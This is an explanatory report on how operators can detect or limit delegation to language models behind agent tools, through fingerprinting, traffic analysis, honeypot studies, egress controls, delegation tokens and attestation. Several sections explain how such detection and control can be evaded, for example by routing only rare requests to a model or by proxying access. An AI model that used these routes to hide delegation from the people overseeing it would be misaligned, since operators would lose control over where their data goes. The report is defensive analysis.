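Researchers call identifying a model from its behaviour "fingerprinting". *Say Shibboleth* (2026) distinguishes active fingerprinting, in which the tester chooses the questions, from passive fingerprinting, in which the tester only observes answers to other people's questions. A gateway is normally passive, but it becomes active if it sends test calls.

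Parikh's active method identifies a model from its one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell". Most models give similar answers, but each differs from the others in consistent ways. For example, a model that answers "petrichor" where others answer "lavender" tends to give that answer again. Parikh counted how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then attributed new answers to the model most likely to have given them. With forty answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Adding a system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

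The method works well for checking what a model provider sells. Parikh tested 96 commercial endpoints advertised as serving particular open models, and 92 matched the advertised model. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20.

The method only partly applies to tools. An agent that accepts any task, such as the one behind DialogBrain's `agent_handoff`, might well answer forty strange questions, which would be strong evidence of a model. But `summarize_contract` would probably return an error or empty fields if it received "Name a smell" instead of a contract, whether or not it used a model. The scoring also has no category for "no model", so the method would still rank all 94 models if the endpoint were A2A's Echo Bot, which doesn't run one.

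Other methods compare an endpoint with a known reference. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether resellers serve the model they advertise. It uses obscure questions to which the genuine model gives a consistent answer, even a wrong one, and counts how often a reseller's answers differ. It detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models.

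Several rival methods did much worse when Fang and colleagues varied the system prompt, the temperature and the use of retrieved documents. LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers to eight fixed probes, wrongly rejected the genuine model in 19 of 30 trials, and another method, MET, did so in 29 of 30. This matters for tools because a server's developer normally wraps the model in their own prompt, so such conditions are usual.

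KBF coped with those changes, but it needs a reference model to compare with. So does the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which compares an endpoint with an authentic copy of the model on the tester's own machine. A gateway with no information on whether a tool uses a model has no basis for choosing a reference.

Passive methods avoid test calls, and some work on encrypted traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for 60,000 interactions. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average success rate across the ten models) using only the size, direction and timing of the data packets. Bursts (runs of packets travelling in the same direction) were the most useful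 clues. They were informative because the server sent each piece of text as soon as the model had generated it.

This result provides little evidence about tools. Every endpoint in the experiment was a streaming language model, so the classifier never had to recognize a plain tool. An MCP tool's result also arrives as one finished message, so the client can't observe the timing with which any model behind it generated the text.

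Pouryousef and colleagues also studied groups of agents, and could identify with up to 90.7% accuracy which of ten kinds of task a group was doing. But their observer saw the traffic between the agents and their models, not the messages between agents, which are all that a gateway in front of a remote agent sees.

AgentPrint, the method in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), examines the traffic between users and agents, which is closer to what a gateway carries. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that AgentPrint identifies which agent produced the traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no mistakes. It adds that such methods require trained classifiers for each agent and provider, and that their answers are only probable. To adapt one, an operator would need many correctly labelled examples of plain and model-backed tools, and there appears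 to be no public collection of these. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reports a similar need for large and varied datasets to tell AI agents from ordinary bots among a website's visitors.

### A comparison of models with ordinary code

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the gateway's problem because it compared real software with imitations run by a model. It used 16 small web applications, including a shopping cart and a wiki. Each application had real versions in ordinary Python code and a honeypot in which a language model wrote every reply. AI hacking agents then tried to break in, with instructions to stop and report if they believed they had found a honeypot.

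On average, the agents reported only 24% of the model-run honeypots. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, flagged systems as suspicious more often than the others, but in one comparison it flagged 26% of the real applications as well as 33% of the model-run honeypots.

However, the agents were looking for honeypots, not models. They flagged the study's simple rule-based honeypots, which used no model, far more often than the model-run ones. Gemini CLI also faced two versions of Trapster, an existing honeypot program, and flagged the one with a model in 99% of runs and the one without in 97%. The agents seem to have been detecting poor imitations, whether or not a model produced them.

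Measuring reply times might have worked better. The five main models had median reply times of 3.3 to 13.7 seconds, while Trapster's fixed rules took about a millisecond. The real applications were probably fast too, since most did small jobs on a local machine. If so, a one-second cut-off could have separated most of the real applications from the honeypots.

That cut-off would work much less well on the tools agents actually use. A browser tool can take many seconds to load a page without using a model. Some models also reply quickly. When Vero and colleagues tried DiffusionGemma, a model designed to generate many tokens at once, its median reply time was 0.6 seconds.

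The ratio of delay to tokens generated also varies between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 454 tokens per reply on average and took 3.7 seconds, while GPT-5.4 Nano generated 89 and took 4.3 seconds. These counts include reasoning tokens, which a caller wouldn't see.

### The limit on any test

A better test can help only as far as the two kinds of traffic differ. Let *P* be the distribution of traffic from plain tools, which gives the probability of each pattern a gateway might observe, and let *Q* be the same for model-backed endpoints. The total variation distance between them is:

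TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

The sum covers every possible pattern *x*. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. It also equals the largest possible difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to the same set of patterns.

A test flags traffic that falls in some set of patterns *A*. Its false-alarm rate is the share of plain traffic in that set, *P*(*A*), and its miss rate is the share of model-backed traffic outside it, 1 − *Q*(*A*). Adding them gives:

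false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − (*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)) ≥ 1 − TV(*P*, *Q*)

Suppose a gateway records only whether a reply is fast, medium or slow, with these made-up probabilities:

| Reply | Plain (*P*) | Model-backed (*Q*) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Slow | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The differences add up to 1 and the distance is half that, 0.5, so the two error rates of any test using only this information must total at least 50%. The best test flags medium and slow replies, with 30% false alarms and 20% misses. Flagging only slow replies reduces false alarms to 10% but raises misses to 50%, for a total of 60%.

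The gateway could increase the distance by measuring more than time, such as wording and errors. Repeated calls are of limited help. A hundred calls would measure an endpoint's speed precisely, but a plain tool that is always slow would still look like a model. If the two contract servers described earlier returned the same fields after the same delay, the distance between them would be 0, and no test could do better than guessing.

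Nobody appears to have measured *P* and *Q* for real tools. *Honeyval* gives a rough minimum for the distance between them in its own setting, because a test's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate can't exceed that distance. Gemini CLI had a detection rate of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, so the distance was at least about 0.07. It was probably much higher, because the models replied so slowly.

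### False alarms when model-backed tools are rare

Even a good test raises many false alarms if few tools are model-backed. Suppose a gateway offers 5,000 tools, roughly as many as Uber's, and 5% of them are model-backed. The test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- Of the 250 model-backed tools, it flags 225 and misses 25.
- Of the 4,750 plain tools, it flags about 238.

A flagged tool is therefore slightly more likely to be plain than model-backed, even though both error rates seem low. The assumed rates are also optimistic, since they require a total variation distance of at least 0.85.

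The result depends heavily on the share of tools that are model-backed, which is still unknown. With the same test and 5,000 tools:

| Share that is model-backed | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 248 | 15% |
| 5% | 225 | 238 | 49% |
| 20% | 900 | 200 | 82% |

In the middle row, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5% for 90% of the flags to be correct. A test with Gemini CLI's rates would do far worse than the assumed one, flagging about 83 model-backed tools and 1,235 plain ones. Only 6% of its flags would be correct, barely more than with tools picked at random.

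The assumed test would still save a reviewer a lot of work, because checking the 463 flagged tools would find 225 of the 250 that use a model. Blocking all 463 automatically would disable 238 plain tools and leave 25 model-backed ones running. Testing every call would be harder to manage. Snap's employees and their main assistant made about 1.6 million tool calls in a week, and if nearly all of those went to plain tools, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce around 80,000 false alarms that week.

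### Endpoints that use a model for only some requests

The calculations so far treat each endpoint as either plain or model-backed, but some endpoints use a model for only some requests. *LLMHoney* (Malhotra, 2025) describes a honeypot that answers common commands from a stored dictionary and sends only new ones to a language model. Developers of ordinary tools have the same reason to do this, since stored answers are faster and cheaper.

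If a share *r* of an endpoint's requests goes to a model and the rest look like plain traffic, the endpoint's traffic has the distribution (1 − *r*)*P* + *rQ*. Its distance from plain traffic is *r* × TV(*P*, *Q*). In the reply-time example, an endpoint that used a model for 10% of requests would have a distance of 0.05 instead of 0.5, so the error rates of any test on a single call would add up to at least 95%.

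A longer record helps here because it may show mostly fast replies with a few slow ones. But a plain tool that caches its recent results also answers repeated requests quickly and new ones slowly.

Fang and colleagues measured a version of this problem in simulations of a reseller that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Their method detected the substitution 95% of the time only when the cheaper model handled at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the two models. They had a reference model and specially designed questions. A gateway without these could probably detect the substitution that reliably only if the cheaper model handled a larger share.

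Mixing in stored answers doesn't always make a model harder to notice. When Vero and colleagues added a store of earlier replies to a honeypot run by Gemini 3 Flash, the rate at which Gemini CLI detected the honeypot rose from 38% to 59%. The honeypot also passed fewer tests of whether it worked like the real application, so the stored replies may have contradicted what the agent had already done. Letting the honeypot answer some requests from fixed templates left the detection rate almost unchanged, at 41%.

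A trial period may also miss the model entirely. If an endpoint sends a random 2% of requests to a model, there is a 36% chance that none of the first fifty calls will reach it. In a design like Malhotra's, the model instead receives the requests that the stored answers don't cover, so an endpoint could handle months of routine requests with ordinary code and pass the first unusual contract to a model.

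## Limiting delegation when endpoints cannot be classified

An operator can limit delegation without knowing which endpoints use a model. It can restrict which endpoints its agents reach, what those endpoints connect to, and which data, permissions and money go with a request. Most of these measures work well on software the operator runs, but on other companies' services they depend heavily on the provider's cooperation.

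### Approved endpoints and source review

An approved list relies on a person's decision instead of an automatic test. A reviewer checks a server's code for bundled models, agent frameworks and calls to model providers, then approves specific tools in a specific version. The gateway blocks all other tools and versions.

Approving a server should not approve all its tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed extension to MCP, makes this a rule. The server publishes a document at a fixed address, and the host checks the server's identity and clearance before admitting it. The host then authorizes the tools separately. Public MCP servers don't publish such documents yet, so the host relies on a locally signed file.

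Source review works only if the reviewer can read everything that runs. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) considers a signed release that works correctly but contains hidden code. A signature helps against such a release only if the key's owner is trustworthy, and a scan only if the code is readable. A model call may also be in an outside package the server uses, or depend on a setting someone turns on later. The operator therefore has to build the server from the reviewed code, pin its package versions and repeat the review after each update.

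None of this is possible for a remote service whose code is private. Approving such a service amounts to trusting its provider.

### Outgoing traffic on the operator's own servers

An operator that hosts a server can also block it from reaching outside models. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine that can reach only approved network addresses and doesn't inherit the host's credentials. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also advises blocking all other outgoing traffic by default. It cites an analysis in which the software company Docker found that 33% of tools allowed unrestricted network access.

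For a delegation ban, the arrangement could work as follows:

1. The server runs in a container that holds no model provider's key.
2. The network blocks every outgoing connection except those on a short list.
3. The only address on that list that leads to a model is the operator's own model gateway.
4. The gateway holds the provider's key and logs each prompt with the name of the server that sent it.

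If an update adds a direct call to a model provider, the call fails. If the update makes the call through the gateway, the call appears in the log and the operator can block it. This catches changes that a source review missed, and nobody has to recognize a model from its behaviour.

Limits on memory and processor time would rule out large models, but a small one could still run inside the container without a network connection. The list of approved addresses is a bigger weakness. If the server may contact a translation service or a ticket system, that service may use a model of its own, and the operator then has the same classification problem with that service.

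### Credentials that a recipient can't pass on

A remote agent may need access to the caller's systems. For example, the contract agent might have to fetch amendments from the law firm's document store. If the firm gave the agent a lawyer's password, the agent could pass it to any other agent.

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access, offers a safer method. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, defines the procedure:

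1. The contract agent sends two tokens to the firm's authorization server, the service that issues tokens. One represents the lawyer and the other represents the agent.
2. The authorization server checks its policy. The lawyer's token can include a `may_act` field that names who may act for the lawyer.
3. If the policy allows it, the authorization server issues a new token for the document store.

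The main part of the new token might look like this:

```json
{"sub": "lawyer-17",
 "scope": "contracts:read",
 "act": {"sub": "contract-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "firm-agent"}}}
```

The contract agent is acting for the lawyer, and the firm's own agent acted before it. But the document store must base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. The standard treats earlier actors as "informational only", so the nested list records delegation but doesn't limit it.

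*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, proposes stronger controls. It recommends tying each token to a cryptographic key that only its recipient holds, so that a copy is useless to anyone else. An authorization server could mark some permissions as impossible to delegate, and no transfer could broaden the permissions. The server would sign a record of every transfer. If the delegating agent signed it too, neither could invent the transfer alone, and the agent could not later deny it.

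These controls stop an agent from passing on its access, but not from using it on someone else's behalf. A participant in the forum thread *Access control use cases* considers this the more realistic threat, because the recipient of the access can build a proxy, and a machine-readable interface makes that easy. MCP's tool list is such an interface. The contract agent could fetch an amendment with its own key and send the text to a translation agent, and the document store would receive one valid request.

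*Capability Myths Demolished* (2016), a summary of a 2003 paper by Miller and colleagues, gives a necessary condition for confining delegated rights in a system that can create new actors while it runs. A party must already have an access relationship with another party to pass rights to it. An operator can impose this condition on its own network by blocking connections between programs, but it can't do so on a vendor's network.

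Even an accurate record of a delegation chain may be incomplete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways of recording a chain, some of which disclose only part of it. Another draft, the IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), adds a `sub_profile` field that classifies each actor. If the classes distinguished AI agents from other software, an operator would learn more from this field than from any standard field in MCP or A2A. But the field would cover only actors that appear in the token, so it could miss the translation agent, which never needed a token.

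### Depth counters and trace identifiers

A depth counter limits how many times authority can pass from one agent to the next. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds one into a token for use with MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests. The token's first block sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum depth, which is three by default. Each agent that delegates must add a signed block naming the recipient and the purpose. The new block can narrow the limits but not widen them, and the server that receives the token checks the entire chain. Liu and colleagues recommend a default limit of five transfers, though an operator that bans delegation would want a limit of zero.

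Prakash tested six attacks 100 times each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, while checks on ordinary signed tokens rejected 400. Those checks missed every attempt to exceed the depth limit or leave the purpose blank, because ordinary tokens have neither field. The test shows that the software applies its own rules, but not how the system would perform between companies, because everything ran on one machine. AIP also depends on every server checking tokens correctly. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the security company Knostic, which found that none of them authenticated callers.

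*AgentCap* (2026) allows finer control by requiring an explicit rule for each transfer. The rule names the types of agent delegating and receiving, and sets a maximum delegation depth. A law firm could write a rule that lets its research agent delegate to a search agent, but none for agents that handle contracts.

In all these systems, the counter tracks transfers of authority, not the use of models. The count doesn't change when a contract agent calls its model thirty times or sends a document to another agent under its own account. But a few plain services that pass a token along could use up the limit.

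Trace identifiers help an operator reconstruct what happened. Model Context Protocol documents a convention for carrying them in a request's `_meta` field, as in this example from Model Context Protocol:

```json
{"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"}}
```

The longest number identifies the whole job, and the next one identifies the step that sent the request. If every service copies the job's number into its own requests and shares its logs, the operator can put the steps in order. A trace that ends at a vendor's server doesn't show that the work ended there, because the vendor may not have copied the number or shared its logs. The convention sets no maximum depth, so an operator could carry its own depth counter in `baggage`, a related key for extra values, but an outside service could drop it.

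### Contracts with outside providers

A contract can set conditions that the operator has no technical way to enforce. It can forbid all language models or only agent loops, depending on which definition suits the operator's purpose. It can also name the companies that may receive data, require notice before a provider puts a model behind an existing tool, and give the operator a right to inspect records. This works only if the operator has enough bargaining power to get these terms and the provider knows what its own suppliers do.

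*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, considers a chain in which agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. A has no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal C's identity. The paper proposes that B check C's work and send A a signed report on it. A then monitors how well B monitors C, ideally with a third party certifying B's methods. If C's mistake causes a loss, A claims against B, and B claims against C.

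For longer chains they suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and request new authority from the person who started the job.

This arrangement handles accountability well because the operator always has someone to hold responsible, but it is weaker at detecting models. B's report would mention a model only if the contract required it, and B's signature proves who wrote the report, not that it is true. If B secretly breaks a promise of confidentiality, the operator may never find out, and compensation can't make the document secret again. The framework is also still a proposal, and Prakash says its delegation tokens have no working implementation.

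### Attestation of running software

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of what software is running on a machine. It is the only technical measure here that could show an operator what code a remote service runs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The provider loads its program into a trusted execution environment, a protected region of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or change.
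2. The platform computes a measurement, a short code that depends on every part of the loaded program.
3. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement. The document can also include a fresh random number and the connection's key, to show that it applies to the current connection.
4. The caller checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

A match shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe or uses a model. To find that out, someone has to audit the source code and build it in a way that always produces the same measurement. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of such builds, notes that the work takes more time and expertise than most end users have. An operator would probably have to rely on an independent auditor.

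Suppose the company with the fixed-code contract server publishes the server's source code, and an auditor confirms that the program contains no model and opens no outgoing connections. A matching measurement would then be strong evidence for the law firm that `summarize_contract` is a plain tool.

The measurement covers only the program's initial code and data, so the evidence is much weaker if the program contacts other services. The auditor must also check that no later setting can turn on a model. Many providers would probably refuse to publish their code. Developers would also have to agree on how to send the evidence. In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues noted that A2A had no standard header for it.

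### What AttestMCP attests

AttestMCP, the extension that Maloyan and Namiot proposed in January 2026, uses "attestation" in a different sense. A server receives a certificate from an authority run by a platform company such as Anthropic or Cursor. To qualify, the owner of a commercial server must prove control of the server's internet domain, and an open-source developer must prove control of the package's account. The certificate identifies the server and lists the kinds of MCP feature it may offer, such as tools or resources, but contains no measurement of the running code.

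AttestMCP also authenticates each message, labels sampling requests with their source and requires the user's approval before data passes from one server to another. Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on five servers, including one they built to be hostile, with three models from 2024. AttestMCP reduced the attacks' overall success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%, and its checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message when the client had no stored certificate.

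The researchers assumed that users read approval requests carefully, and they didn't test attacks designed to defeat AttestMCP itself. It is also unclear how much AttestMCP interferes with useful work. With AttestMCP, attacks that spread between servers succeeded 8.7% of the time. In a separate comparison, the rate was the same under a complete block on data passing between servers, which reduced the share of tasks completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. The rate was 31.7% when users could approve transfers, which is AttestMCP's default.

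AttestMCP does almost nothing to limit how servers use models. A server certified for tools could put an agent behind every tool without affecting its certificate. Refusing to certify a server for sampling wouldn't stop it from calling a model provider directly. The approval rule covers only data that passes through the host, so it doesn't apply to what a server sends from its own network.

### Three endpoints compared

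Suppose the law firm's agent can reach three endpoints. The first is the firm's own MCP server, which searches archived contracts. The second is a vendor's hosted `summarize_contract` tool, whose code is private. The third is a purchasing agent that Acme Ltd, one of the firm's customers, offers through A2A.

| Measure | Firm's archive server | Vendor's hosted tool | Customer's A2A agent |
|---|---|---|---|
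| Approved list | Covers code the firm has read | Covers the vendor, not its code | Covers Acme, not its code |
| Outgoing-traffic control | Blocks or logs calls to outside models | None | None |
| Tokens and depth limits | Enforceable, because the firm runs both ends | Cover only access to the firm's systems | Cover only access to the firm's systems |
| Trace identifiers | Complete, if the firm logs every step | Useful if the vendor shares its logs | Useful if Acme shares its logs |
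| Contract | Unnecessary | Can restrict models and suppliers | Possible, but awkward to demand from a customer |
| Attestation | Rarely needed | Possible if an auditor can inspect the code | Possible, but unlikely |
| What remains unknown | Whether a small model runs locally, or an approved outside service uses one | Whether a model reads the contract, and who else receives it | Which model and tools Acme uses, and who else receives the work |

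The firm has good control over the archive server because it reads the code and lets the server connect only to the document store. If an update adds summaries written by an outside model, the server's connection to that model fails and the firm sees the attempt in its network log.

Tokens give the firm little protection when it uses the vendor's tool, because the request contains the full text of the contract and the tool needs no access to the firm's systems. The firm can rely on its agreement with the vendor, remove names before sending the text, or not send it.

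Acme's agent probably uses a model, so a delegation ban would block requests to it by default, whatever they contain. But the risk depends greatly on what the firm sends. Sending Acme its own supply contract reveals little, because Acme already has it, whereas sending Acme another customer's contract would be a serious breach.

### Rules about data, permissions and spending

An operator could instead regulate what a request can reveal, change or cost, whether or not a model is present. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) supports much of this view. It argues that the danger in a delegation chain comes from failing to narrow authority, not from passing it on. An agent asked to summarize a document, for example, shouldn't inherit permission to change it. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend giving each agent only the permissions its part of the job requires,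 and using signed spending mandates to cap losses.

Such rules also cover plain tools, which can leak data or delete files just as an agent can. And the operator can apply many of them before a request leaves its own systems, without knowing what is behind the endpoint. How well they would replace a ban depends on its purpose:

| Purpose of the ban | Would these rules meet it? |
|---|---|
| Limit spending | Yes, if one account tracks all charges or the provider charges a fixed price |
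| Prevent harmful actions in the operator's systems | Largely, if permissions are narrow enough |
| Keep data from unapproved companies | Partly, because the operator can withhold data but can't follow it after sending it |
| Explain how the software reached an answer | No |
| Keep a promise that no AI will process a document | No |

Putting a budget in each token isn't enough to limit total spending. In AIP, the budget caps a single token and doesn't track a running balance. An agent with a $5 budget could give ten other agents $1 each, and all ten tokens would be valid even though they add up to $10. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes the related point that narrowing tokens without contacting a central system can't settle which agent owns a given credit. A shared account that deducts every charge would solve this.

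Rules about data are harder to enforce once the first recipient has the data. The firm can refuse to send a confidential contract to the vendor, but once it has sent one, it depends on the vendor's promises just as it would under a ban. Even so, a rule about recipients suits confidentiality better than a rule about models.

The other two purposes depend on how the software produces its answer. Knowing that a model call was cheap and read-only doesn't help a bank that must explain its loan decisions. If a customer has forbidden the use of AI on its documents, an AI summary breaks the agreement even if it leaks nothing and costs nothing. For this work, the operator should use either software whose code and outgoing traffic it controls or a service whose code is attested and audited.

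Rules about effects are also hard to specify. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that nobody has settled how to define a task's limits precisely enough for machines and clearly enough for users. Permission to read a contract is easy to write, but a rule that the contract be used only to find its end date is much harder to enforce once a remote agent has the text.
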